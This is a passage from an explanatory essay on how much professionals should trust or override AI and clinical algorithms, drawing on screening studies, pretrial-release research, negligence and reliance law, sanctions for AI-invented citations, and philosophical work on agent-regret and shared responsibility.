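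Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

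Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. A doctor who still ignored its alerts because of the 2021 results would be relying on an outdated record. But she would need to know which version her hospital uses, because more than 100 organisations were still using the first one in August 2025.

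Even the new version needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. With a threshold of 37, the first system would have missed many more patients.

### Records go out of date

An algorithm's performance can change even if the algorithm doesn't. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which a software upgrade by an X-ray manufacturer changed how well an AI read the images. Medical knowledge also changes. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on cases where clinical guidance had recently changed. On average, the models' plans followed the new guidance 71% of the time, and they often gave the old recommendation instead. Supplying the updated guidance raised the average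 by 15 percentage points.

An algorithm's bad track record can go out of date too. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites an analysis of 83 studies of earlier AI models, which found an average diagnostic accuracy of 52.1%, about 16 percentage points below expert physicians. That figure would be a poor excuse for a doctor to reject a current model's diagnosis, because it describes earlier models.

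After an update, the 3,000 clean cases from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, especially if the change was small, but a clinician shouldn't treat them as 3,000 tests of it.

### Where does AI now do better than doctors?

Several recent studies compare AI with doctors on the same kind of task. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US physicians work through difficult written cases with a customised GPT-4. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) compared the AI system OrthoPilot with 81 orthopaedic physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model and physicians diagnosed emergency patients from their medical information. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on primary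 care cases. Cusacovich and colleagues, using simulated consultations, and Bergamaschi and colleagues, using management plans, compared how doctors did with and without AI.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning about difficult written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Orthopaedic diagnosis (*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*) | 53–61% | – | 76% |
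| Emergency diagnosis, right or nearly right (Semafor) | 55% | – | 67% |
| Initial treatment in primary care, score out of 100 (*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*) | 61 | – | 63–87 |
| Diagnosis in simulated consultations (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 65% | 75% | – |
| Management plans that follow guidance (Bergamaschi and colleagues) | 50.5% | 70% | – |
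| Treatment of complex sepsis (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 47% | 56% | 32% |

AI alone did better than doctors alone in every comparison except complex sepsis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who worked with the AI did no better than the AI alone, though the AI's figure comes from only 30 answers, and the paper's abstract gives it as 90%. So the premise that the algorithm is more reliable now often holds for diagnosing a patient from a good written description.

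The algorithm's track record is less secure for treatment. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is harder to define for a treatment recommendation than for a diagnosis. Bergamaschi and colleagues measured whether plans followed published guidance. They note that doctors write shorter plans and that more than half the cases involved hospital or specialist care. They also cite a large primary care trial in which AI improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Peter Brodeur, a lead author on the emergency study, warns that a model can get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

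AI and radiologists are closer in accuracy in breast screening. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and at the two London centres another pair settled any disagreement. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with an AI. This process found 49.2% of all the cancers, including those diagnosed later, compared with 48.0% with two human readers, and it gave slightly fewer false alarms. These differences are small, and the first could easily be chance. The algorithm in Anna's case makes a third as many mistakes as she does, which is a bigger advantage than this study supports.

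### How often are overrides right?

Warren and colleagues' study also has one of the most detailed records of overrides. The pairs of readers who settled disagreements overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,400 women, of whom 2,307 did not have cancer and 93 did. So 96% of these overrides were right, which makes the readers look much better than the clinicians who read ear images, whose overrides were right only 32% of the time.

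But 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because most women whom a screening algorithm flags don't have cancer. Among the women whose flags the readers dismissed, 3.9% had cancer. A risk of that size may well justify another test, though a recall might not have found all 93 cancers. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position. The original screening had found only 13 of the 93 cancers.

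Radiologists may also be too reluctant to act on an AI's suspicion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) reports on nearly 55,000 women whose scans were read by two radiologists and an AI. When only one radiologist had flagged a scan, a panel recalled 14.2% of the women, and 3.4% of those had cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, the panel recalled 4.6%, but 22% of those had cancer. This suggests that the panel demanded stronger evidence when the suspicion came from the AI. It doesn't show that the panel should have recalled many more women, because those it didn't recall may have had a much lower risk.

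Some overrides have good grounds. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 extra scans, from which readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed more than half of the extra flags after looking at earlier scans, which the AI hadn't used. Carla did the same when she recognised an old scar. Other overrides are more like Dana's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged and the reader had dismissed.

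To find out whether overriding helps, we have to compare decisions that include overrides with those the algorithm would have made alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made this comparison in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

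NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. On average, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The better judges paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm didn't consider, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They had about as many years of experience as the weaker judges, so experience alone doesn't show that someone's overrides can be trusted.

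### When does overriding need a special reason?

The radiologist at the screening clinic, who is right 85% of the time, disagrees with the algorithm about whether a patient has cancer and clears the patient. The table shows how the patient's risk varies with the algorithm's track record, and who needs a special reason for their choice, if the other assumptions stay the same.

| What is known about the algorithm | Cancer risk if she follows it and clears | Cancer risk if she overrides it and clears | Who needs a special reason? |
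| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its record is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Someone who follows |
| Worse than she is (right 75% of the time) | 1.9% | 0.5% | Someone who follows |
| As good as she is (85%) | 1.0% | 1.0% | Neither |
| Better on average (95%) | 0.3% | 3% | Someone who overrides |
| Better in every known subgroup, and overrides lower accuracy | Lower in every subgroup | Higher in every subgroup | Someone who overrides, and the reason must be stronger |

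If nobody knows how accurate the algorithm is, a radiologist who follows it against her own trained judgment is relying on advice that might be worthless, so she deserves more blame than a radiologist who overrides it. But if her hospital sent her test results showing that the algorithm is accurate and she never read them, it is hard to excuse her when she overrides it and a patient is harmed as a result.

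If a doctor is known to be more accurate than the algorithm, following it exposes her patient to nearly four times the risk. She then deserves more blame for following it than for overriding it, although mock jurors tend to be harder on doctors who override. She may still look at its output, since even poor advice can prompt a doctor to reconsider, as it may have done for the sepsis physicians.

When the professional and the algorithm are equally good, the risk is 1% whether she follows it or overrides it, so there is no reason to blame her more for overriding it, or for her to feel guiltier about doing so.

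The burden of justification shifts gradually once the algorithm is better than she is. If it is right 86% of the time and she is right 85%, it is right in only 52% of their disagreements, so a fairly weak reason can justify an override. If it is right 95% of the time, it is right in 77% of them. Her own answer then becomes the more likely one only if she has new evidence that is more than three times as likely if she is right as if the algorithm is. The scar that Carla recognised was enough, because it was ten times as common among false alarms as among cancers. Good evidence that the patient belongs to a group where the algorithm does badly could also be enough, but a stronger feeling that the scan looks harmless usually isn't.

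In the last row, she also knows that overriding makes decisions worse on average. Without that knowledge, she could hope that her reasons for overriding picked out the algorithm's mistakes, but she now knows that her colleagues' reasons mostly didn't, even though they presumably seemed just as good to them. If she overrides the algorithm because this patient seems different, and the patient is harmed, she has very little excuse.

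A professional can still be justified in overriding the algorithm if she knows a fact it didn't have, such as a lump. A good record of her own, like that of the judges who did better than the algorithm, can also justify an override, but only if it is long enough. Ten correct overrides in a row are too few, because she could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

A professional who follows an algorithm with a strong record deserves little blame if it turns out to be wrong, provided she checked what only she could check. But the record covers only tested groups. If her patient belongs to an untested group, the algorithm's reliability for that patient may be closer to unknown, and she needs a reason to think the record applies.

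### What should one bad mistake change?

Even a very accurate algorithm will make some mistakes that look terrible. Suppose an algorithm with 3,000 clean cases misses a large tumour. The upper bound on its error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If it had only 39 clean cases before the mistake, the bound rises from about 7% to 11%. Both bounds are still below the error rate of a radiologist who is wrong about 15% of scans.

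The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study reacted too strongly to a single case. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw next. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A radiologist who overrode the algorithm for weeks because of one notorious miss would be making a similar mistake. Knowing the error rate can help people keep a single failure in proportion, and it made mock jurors more lenient.

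However, one mistake can be a good reason to investigate. Suppose the hospital has bought a scanner, and there is a 1% chance that the algorithm is right about only 70% of the new scanner's images instead of 98.4%. If the algorithm is wrong about the first image, that chance rises to about 16%. If it is also wrong about the second, the chance rises to 78%.

After the first mistake, the radiologist should report it and look more carefully at images from that scanner. After the second, she should stop relying on the algorithm for those images until someone finds out what is wrong, though she could still rely on it for images from the old scanner. If she kept following it on images from the new scanner and missed a cancer, its good record on the old one would no longer excuse her.

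## What do courts and professional rules accept as reasonable reliance?

Anna's excuse is that she had good grounds to trust the algorithm and that trusting it was the careful thing to do. Courts have long judged similar excuses from company directors who relied on accountants, clients who relied on lawyers and surgeons who relied on anaesthetists. Judges and legislators have therefore had to spell out which facts make reliance reasonable, and real disputes have tested their answers. Those answers can't settle who deserves blame, because the law also has to keep trials manageable and decide who pays.

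### How negligence law measures fault

A patient who sues her doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor fell short of what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the harm. A missed cancer isn't enough by itself to prove either. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts apply this test. In the leading case, Bolam (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about these precautions at the time. The patient lost, because a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did.

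The test also guards against hindsight. In Roe v Minister of Health (1954), disinfectant had seeped through invisible cracks into ampoules of anaesthetic, which then paralysed two patients. The court found no negligence because nobody knew about this danger at the time of the operations. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a cricket ball hit out of the ground struck a woman in the road. The club knew this could happen, but the risk was so small that it was reasonable to go on playing. Anna's case is closer to Bolton, because she knew that about 3 in 1,000 patients like hers have cancer. Berz suggests that courts could reason similarly about a medical AI that brings substantial benefits and has reasonable safeguards.

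So far the law has supported the moral argument for excusing Anna, but legal liability doesn't always match moral blame. The legal standard is objective, so a trainee who does his best can be negligent because he lacks a competent doctor's skill, even if he deserves little blame. Beth was at fault, but her carelessness probably made no difference to the patient. The patient therefore can't prove that it caused the harm, and Beth owes her no compensation.

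### How custom can change the answer

Under Bolam, whether a doctor was negligent depends partly on what other doctors do. Suppose radiologists gradually adopt an algorithm whose accuracy stays the same. The table applies Berz's account to Anna, who followed the algorithm against her own suspicion, and to Dana, who overrode its flag because she trusted what she saw. English courts often use guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) as evidence of good practice.

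| Stage | Anna follows | Dana overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few radiologists use the algorithm | She must show that a responsible body of radiologists would have relied on it | Probably protected, since most radiologists still rely on their own reading |
| NICE recommends it | She has strong evidence that she acted reasonably | She has to give a clinical explanation |
| Its use is customary | She did what competent radiologists ordinarily do | Probably negligent, unless she can point to something about the patient or a known limit of the algorithm |

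Carla, who recognised an old scar that the algorithm couldn't have known about, has a good defence at every stage.

Courts have reason to defer to custom because judges aren't doctors and professionals need to know in advance what the law expects of them. But under this approach, the first doctors to adopt a better method risk liability if it fails, while colleagues who use the old one are safe. Anna's grounds for trusting the algorithm are the same in all three rows, so she is no more to blame in the first than in the last. Dana is no less to blame just because most of her colleagues also ignored the algorithm, since she knew how accurate it was.

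However, following common practice isn't a complete defence. Since the Bolitho case (1997), English courts can reject an accepted medical practice that has no logical basis, for example because new research or technology has overtaken it. Similarly, in 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few other tugs had them. A radiologist who ignored a well-tested algorithm could therefore be negligent before most of her colleagues had started using it.

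Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* (2021) anticipated the last row of the table, warning that if AI became the standard of care, doctors would feel compelled to follow it for fear of liability. Some judges now expect the legal profession to adopt AI. A lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) argues that lawyers and judges have "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace" it. But a professional who must consult an algorithm is not yet obliged to follow it.

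Berz denies that accuracy alone creates a duty to follow an algorithm. The duty would arise only if the system was lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE or settled custom supported its use, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. One of Berz's arguments is that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. This can happen, as it did with the judges who outperformed their algorithm. But the argument bears more on what a patient can prove than on who is at fault. A patient suing Dana would have to show that the algorithm was better than Dana on scans like hers. The patient is unlikely to have the figures, so Dana could win the case despite knowing them herself.

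Requiring an explanation makes more sense before obliging doctors to follow an algorithm than before allowing them to. A court could decline to punish a doctor who rejected advice she couldn't understand, and still excuse another who followed it because of the algorithm's record. Berz also suggests that when the stakes are high, a doctor may need to investigate further before relying on an unexplained output. Courts would have to apply this sparingly, because every missed cancer is serious, and a strict version would make radiologists at the screening clinic recall all 1,415 women whom only they suspected of having cancer.

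### Rules that protect people who rely on others

Some rules protect reliance explicitly. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which applies to many large US companies, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on an expert. They must reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) explains that directors don't have to investigate the expert's report independently. But they lose protection if they learn, for instance from an employee, that the advice is wrong, or if they accept only the advice they like.

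The advice-of-counsel defence works similarly. Someone accused of knowingly breaking the law can argue that a lawyer told her the plan was legal. US courts generally accept this only if she gave the lawyer all the relevant facts, asked before she acted and followed the advice in good faith. In a 2018 case reported by National Law Review, a Delaware court held that a company director's reasonable, good-faith reliance on a lawyer with specific expertise can excuse a breach of duty.

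German law has its own version of the principle of confidence that Verdicchio and Perin would extend to AI. An eye surgeon, for example, needn't recalculate the anaesthetist's doses unless there are signs of a mistake. But in 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the principle after a child suffered severe burns during a squint operation. The anaesthetist was supplying oxygen while the surgeon used a hot instrument to stop bleeding, and together these started a fire. The court held that the two doctors should have coordinated because the danger came from combining their methods.

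These rules differ in detail, but together they suggest four conditions for reasonable reliance.

| Condition | Example from existing rules | What it requires with a mammogram algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source is competent | Someone chose the director's expert with reasonable care | Good tests show how accurate the current version is |
| The question is within its competence | A board can't rely on its lawyer to value a mine | The tests covered patients and scanners like these |
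| It has the relevant information | The client told her lawyer all the relevant facts | The radiologist allows for anything it wasn't given, such as a lump or an older scan |
| There are no warning signs | The surgeon sees no sign that the anaesthetist is making a mistake | Nothing suggests that it is malfunctioning |

Anna met all four conditions if she knew of no lump and the older scans showed nothing unusual. Beth had no evidence for the first condition. Carla couldn't reasonably have relied on the algorithm, because it lacked the older scans that explained the scar. The rules are harder to apply to Dana, because they cover when people may rely on someone, not when they must. A director doesn't break the Delaware rule by rejecting an expert's advice. If Dana was negligent, it is because a competent radiologist would have given the flag more weight.

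Several lawyers doubt that the existing rules protect someone who relies directly on an AI. An article on Mondaq argues that an AI isn't a "person" under the Delaware rule, so directors have to rely on the people who use and validate it. Bell (2026) reads the equivalent Australian rule similarly in *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*. Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out that courts defer to company boards because they assume board decisions reflect human judgment, and that reliance on AI calls this assumption into question.

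Whether the source is a person matters less for blame. A hospital's tests can be at least as good evidence of an algorithm's competence as a diploma is of a doctor's. But a good lawyer will ask for missing facts and admit when a question is outside her field, whereas a simple mammogram algorithm may rate any image it receives. The radiologist therefore has to know what the algorithm needs and where it has been tested. The German fire case is a warning here, because a patient can be harmed if the radiologist wrongly assumes that the algorithm has taken earlier scans into account.

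Australian law requires more of directors than Delaware law does. It presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable only if the director independently assessed the advice. Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, asks how anyone could do this if neither the data nor the reasoning behind an AI's advice is knowable. A director could check how often the system had been right, but that assesses the source and may not satisfy a rule about assessing the advice. If it doesn't, a director could lose the presumption despite having an excellent reason to trust the system.

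The fourth condition covers changes in an algorithm's overall behavior as well as mistakes in individual cases. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, directors who use AI to monitor their company should reconsider their reliance if the AI's performance drifts or it starts raising fewer alerts. Similarly, if a mammogram algorithm suddenly flagged half as many scans, the radiologist should be suspicious even if each "normal" reading looked plausible.

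Bell describes a case of bad reliance. The South Korean game publisher Krafton had agreed to pay up to $250 million extra for a studio it had bought if the studio's games sold well. Krafton's chief executive decided that this was a bad deal. The company's lawyers warned him that dismissing key employees for cause wouldn't remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then turned to ChatGPT and followed most of its recommendations, and a Delaware court found that Krafton had breached the agreement. If the case had been about directors' duties, the chief executive would have had trouble claiming good-faith reliance, because he had set aside competent advice for advice he preferred.

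Delaware law can also protect people who are at fault. Under the reliance rule, bad faith means consciously disregarding one's duties or behaving egregiously, so a director who merely should have known better may escape liability. The law may protect him because investors want boards to take risks, but that doesn't lessen any blame he deserves for his ignorance.

### Why courts are strict about invented citations

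Courts have been much less sympathetic to lawyers who cite cases invented by AI. In the best-known early example, Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers for a man suing an airline in New York over an injury filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, and he had asked it whether one of them was real. The lawyer who signed the brief had relied on this colleague and checked none of the citations. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. But he wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

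Courts have continued to sanction lawyers for AI errors in their filings. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $1,000 in February 2026 after she admitted using AI to draft a brief that cited nonexistent cases. Loudon's *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm. The lawyer admitted that he hadn't verified the research.

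Lawyers who are dishonest about what happened can face much harsher penalties. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), a lawyer filed a brief containing AI hallucinations and made false statements to the court about his use of AI. A federal appeals court suspended him for six months, and the Board then imposed the same suspension. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. She had also neglected clients and committed other violations, so the AI citations alone don't explain the penalty.

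Courts require lawyers to check their citations whether or not AI produced them. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees, for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court didn't expressly find that they had used AI. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, "however generated", according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). A lawyer who had copied the same citations from a trusted colleague without checking them would have broken the same rule.

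This strictness is easy to justify because looking up a case is a quick and decisive check. But Anna could study the suspicious patch for an hour and still not know whether it was cancer, so if courts treated her like the lawyers, they would punish her for skipping a check that nobody can make.

Even if a research tool invented only one case in 100,000, lawyers would need to read the cases they relied on, because a real case may not support their argument. Looking up each citation just to see whether it existed would hardly be worth the time at that error rate. The March 2026 briefs also cited real cases that did not support their arguments, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

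The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible about other legal work. It advises lawyers to understand what a generative AI tool can and can't do, and to decide how much to verify based on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. Her test gives the tool the kind of track record that excuses Anna. The opinion still expects lawyers to check citations before filing them, and not to leave tasks that need professional judgment entirely to the tool.

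Even when a professional has broken a rule, courts can consider how much she was at fault. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers breached professional rules by filing AI-generated citations. The judge fined two of them $3,000 but spared the third, who took responsibility for the errors but had a partial excuse because he had received the brief at the last minute.

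### What medical bodies and the EU expect

Medical regulators also insist that doctors remain responsible, as the guidance from New Zealand and the UK showed. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) advises doctors to be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's recommendation. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This guidance would count against Beth, who is not liable in negligence because her carelessness made no difference. It would also treat followers and overriders more equally than the New Zealand guidance, which calls for reasons mainly from doctors who override.

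However, the Federation's advice doesn't bind state boards. Galatzan (2026), in *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI*, complains that these boards give clinicians little guidance on what to do when an AI contradicts their judgment. Hospitals increasingly decide which AI systems to adopt, while clinicians remain individually liable and may be unable to opt out.

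Good records can help a doctor show that she used her own judgment. Berz discusses an English case in which an employer had failed to take legally required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. Courts could do the same to a hospital that failed to record an algorithm's output and how doctors responded to it. The hospital might then lose a case because of a gap in its records even if the radiologist had acted carefully, so the loss alone would not justify blaming her.

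Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. Berz gives August 2026 as the start date for most of the Act's obligations, but an amendment has since postponed those for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some uses in hiring and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

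Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't address the opposite mistake of trusting oneself too much. A hospital that trained its staff only to resist the algorithm could end up with fewer radiologists like Beth and more like Dana. Article 14 also sets no rate at which overseers should reject a system's output. A radiologist with real authority to override the algorithm can't claim she had no choice, but she may still have had good reason to follow it.

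## Should professionals feel responsible when they are not to blame?

A year after Anna followed the algorithm and cleared her patient, she learns that the patient has cancer. She had good grounds for her decision and checked what she should have, so guilt wouldn't fit. But if she just said that the odds had been good and then opened the next scan, most people would think that something was missing from her response.

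### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab would be horrified too, but the driver would also feel what Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one who killed the child. His friends should try to comfort him, but we would have doubts about a driver who was too easily comforted.

Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, distinguishes agent-regret from other feelings by what it is about. When a driver accidentally kills a child, anyone can regret that the child died, but agent-regret is the driver's regret that *he* killed the child. Guilt is also about something a person did, but it includes the thought that the act was wrong.

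In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) describes the puzzle this creates. We expect something like self-reproach even from a driver who was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed, though he seems to have nothing to reproach himself for. But the driver can feel agent-regret without believing anything false. He did kill the child, which is a terrible thing to have done even if nobody could have expected him to avoid it. Similarly, Anna did send home a woman who had cancer.

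Unlike the driver, who had no warning and will probably never kill anyone again, she had a suspicion that she set aside, and she can expect to miss more cancers. For every 10,000 women screened at the clinic, always following the algorithm means she misses about 4 cancers she would have found by herself and finds about 14 she would have missed. She could hardly keep working if each of the four affected her as the child's death affects the driver. The women whose cancers she finds because of the algorithm have no reason to come back and tell her, so her regret about the four can be fitting and still give her a misleading picture of how well she does her job.

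It matters how other people respond to someone who has caused harm without being at fault. Wojtowicz discusses a real driver, given the name Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. She spent time in a hospital's suicide unit and now rarely leaves her house. She grew impatient with friends who kept telling her that it was "just an accident", and she asked the state's attorney to lock her up. Wojtowicz treats her as faultless for the sake of argument, and suggests that punishment appealed to her because it would at least have recognised that she had done something, whereas her friends spoke as if the death had merely happened to her.

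A colleague who tells Anna that "the algorithm got it wrong" could make the same mistake. The statement is true and may stop her from accusing herself of carelessness, but it leaves out her decision. It would be better to tell her that she made a sensible decision that turned out terribly for this patient. Wojtowicz also warns against the opposite mistake of treating faultless people as wrongdoers, which is unfair to them and makes real wrongdoing seem less important. If a hospital treated Anna the same as Dana, who ignored an accurate flag because she trusted her own eyes, Dana could conclude that her carelessness had made no difference.

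### Taking responsibility without fault

Agent-regret often moves people to do something for the person they harmed. Wolf (2001) argues in *The Moral of Moral Luck* that being willing to do this is a virtue, though one without a name. Someone who has it offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it isn't clear that she was at fault, and apologises instead of getting defensive when she unwittingly hurts someone.

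In Wolf's main example, two truck drivers have both neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one truck and dies, while the other driver gets home safely. Wolf thinks the drivers are equally to blame, because they were equally careless and differed only in luck. But we would be appalled if the first driver felt no worse than the second. Wolf's solution is that the first driver should take responsibility for the death beyond the blame he deserves. Other people shouldn't demand this of him as a punishment, and should try to soften his self-criticism.

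Wolf gives two reasons for calling this a virtue. It is a kind of generosity, since the person gives more than justice requires. It also reflects a healthy understanding that we affect others by accident as well as on purpose. Someone who cared only about what she had intended would cut herself off from other people. As with other virtues, the aim is to take the right amount of responsibility rather than as much as possible.

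A driver who shrugs off a death may disturb us partly because we suspect he hasn't thought hard about whether he was at fault. The same suspicion would be reasonable if Anna declared herself blameless within a minute of hearing about the cancer. But it can't be the only reason the driver disturbs us, because even if a thorough investigation cleared him completely, we would find it chilling if he then felt that the child's death had no more to do with him than any other death in the news.

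The philosopher David Enoch thinks we have a moral power to take responsibility for a harm, and that using it gives us new obligations, much as making a promise does. He also thinks we sometimes have a duty to use this power. On either view, Anna can take responsibility without pretending that she was careless. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) separates three meanings of "taking responsibility": accepting fault, assuming obligations, and fulfilling them. Anna has no reason to accept fault, but she can promise the patient an explanation and a fast referral, and then make sure the patient gets both.

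In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) later applied these ideas to the people who build AI systems, starting from cases where we expect people to take responsibility for what someone else did. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents should apologise and help clean up, not just scold the child as a stranger might. Goetze explains this by saying that the parents are "morally entangled" with the child's behaviour, because nobody can say exactly where their influence ends and the child's own agency begins.

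Computing professionals are entangled with their systems in a similar way. They choose the training data, set the goals and decide when to stop training, so their choices shape how the system behaves even if they couldn't have predicted a particular mistake. Goetze concludes that when the system causes harm, they should help put things right and explain what happened, whether or not they are to blame.

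According to Goetze, the reasons for taking responsibility are stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. This works well for parents, but less well at work. A programmer who works only to pay the rent owes an injured patient no less than a colleague who lives for programming. It would be better to ask how much each shaped the system and what each can do to help.

Anna needs this theory less than the developers do, because she cleared the patient herself. The developers are connected to the patient only through a system that other people decided to use.

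### Sharing responsibility for medical AI

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, discuss a radiologist much like Anna. He suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI more accurate than him confidently rates it benign. He has disagreed with it several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, he would have acted on his suspicion.

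Lang and colleagues think that nobody is fully to blame for this death, but that the patient's family shouldn't have to accept that as the end of the matter. They propose that the people involved voluntarily divide the remaining responsibility among themselves.

| What someone needs to take on | Who should take it on |
| --- | --- |
| Anticipating where the system will make mistakes | Developers |
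| Explaining the system's recommendations to patients and families | Doctors and hospitals |
| Answering for harm it has already caused, for example by apologising or paying costs | Doctors and hospitals |
| Preventing the same mistake from happening again | Developers |

Lang and colleagues describe the choice of whether to take responsibility as "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Supererogatory acts are good acts that go beyond duty, and people can normally decline them without doing wrong. But they say that taking responsibility here is especially praiseworthy, and that refusing is wrong but not blameworthy.

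Their argument that refusing is wrong is unconvincing. They say that everyone is "culpably ignorant of something", because people who adopt an opaque system knowingly give up some insight into how it reaches a diagnosis, while people who reject it stay exposed to human error. But if Anna would have been ignorant of something important whatever she chose, her ignorance alone doesn't show that she chose badly.

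Much of what they propose is also people's duty. Anna owes the patient an explanation because she made the decision, and a developer that learns of a dangerous fault has to try to fix it. Wolf had in mind acts that go beyond duty, such as Anna offering to meet the patient when the hospital would have sent someone else, or the hospital paying for treatment when no court would have required it to.

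Lang and colleagues consider the objection that their proposal is unfair to the radiologist, who arguably ought to follow the more accurate system but then has to bear the burden when it is wrong. They reply that sharing the responsibility makes this burden much smaller, and that everyone involved knew in advance that the system would sometimes fail. This is a good reply if everyone takes their share of responsibility, but if the developer and the hospital stay silent, a doctor who accepts responsibility may end up as a liability sink.

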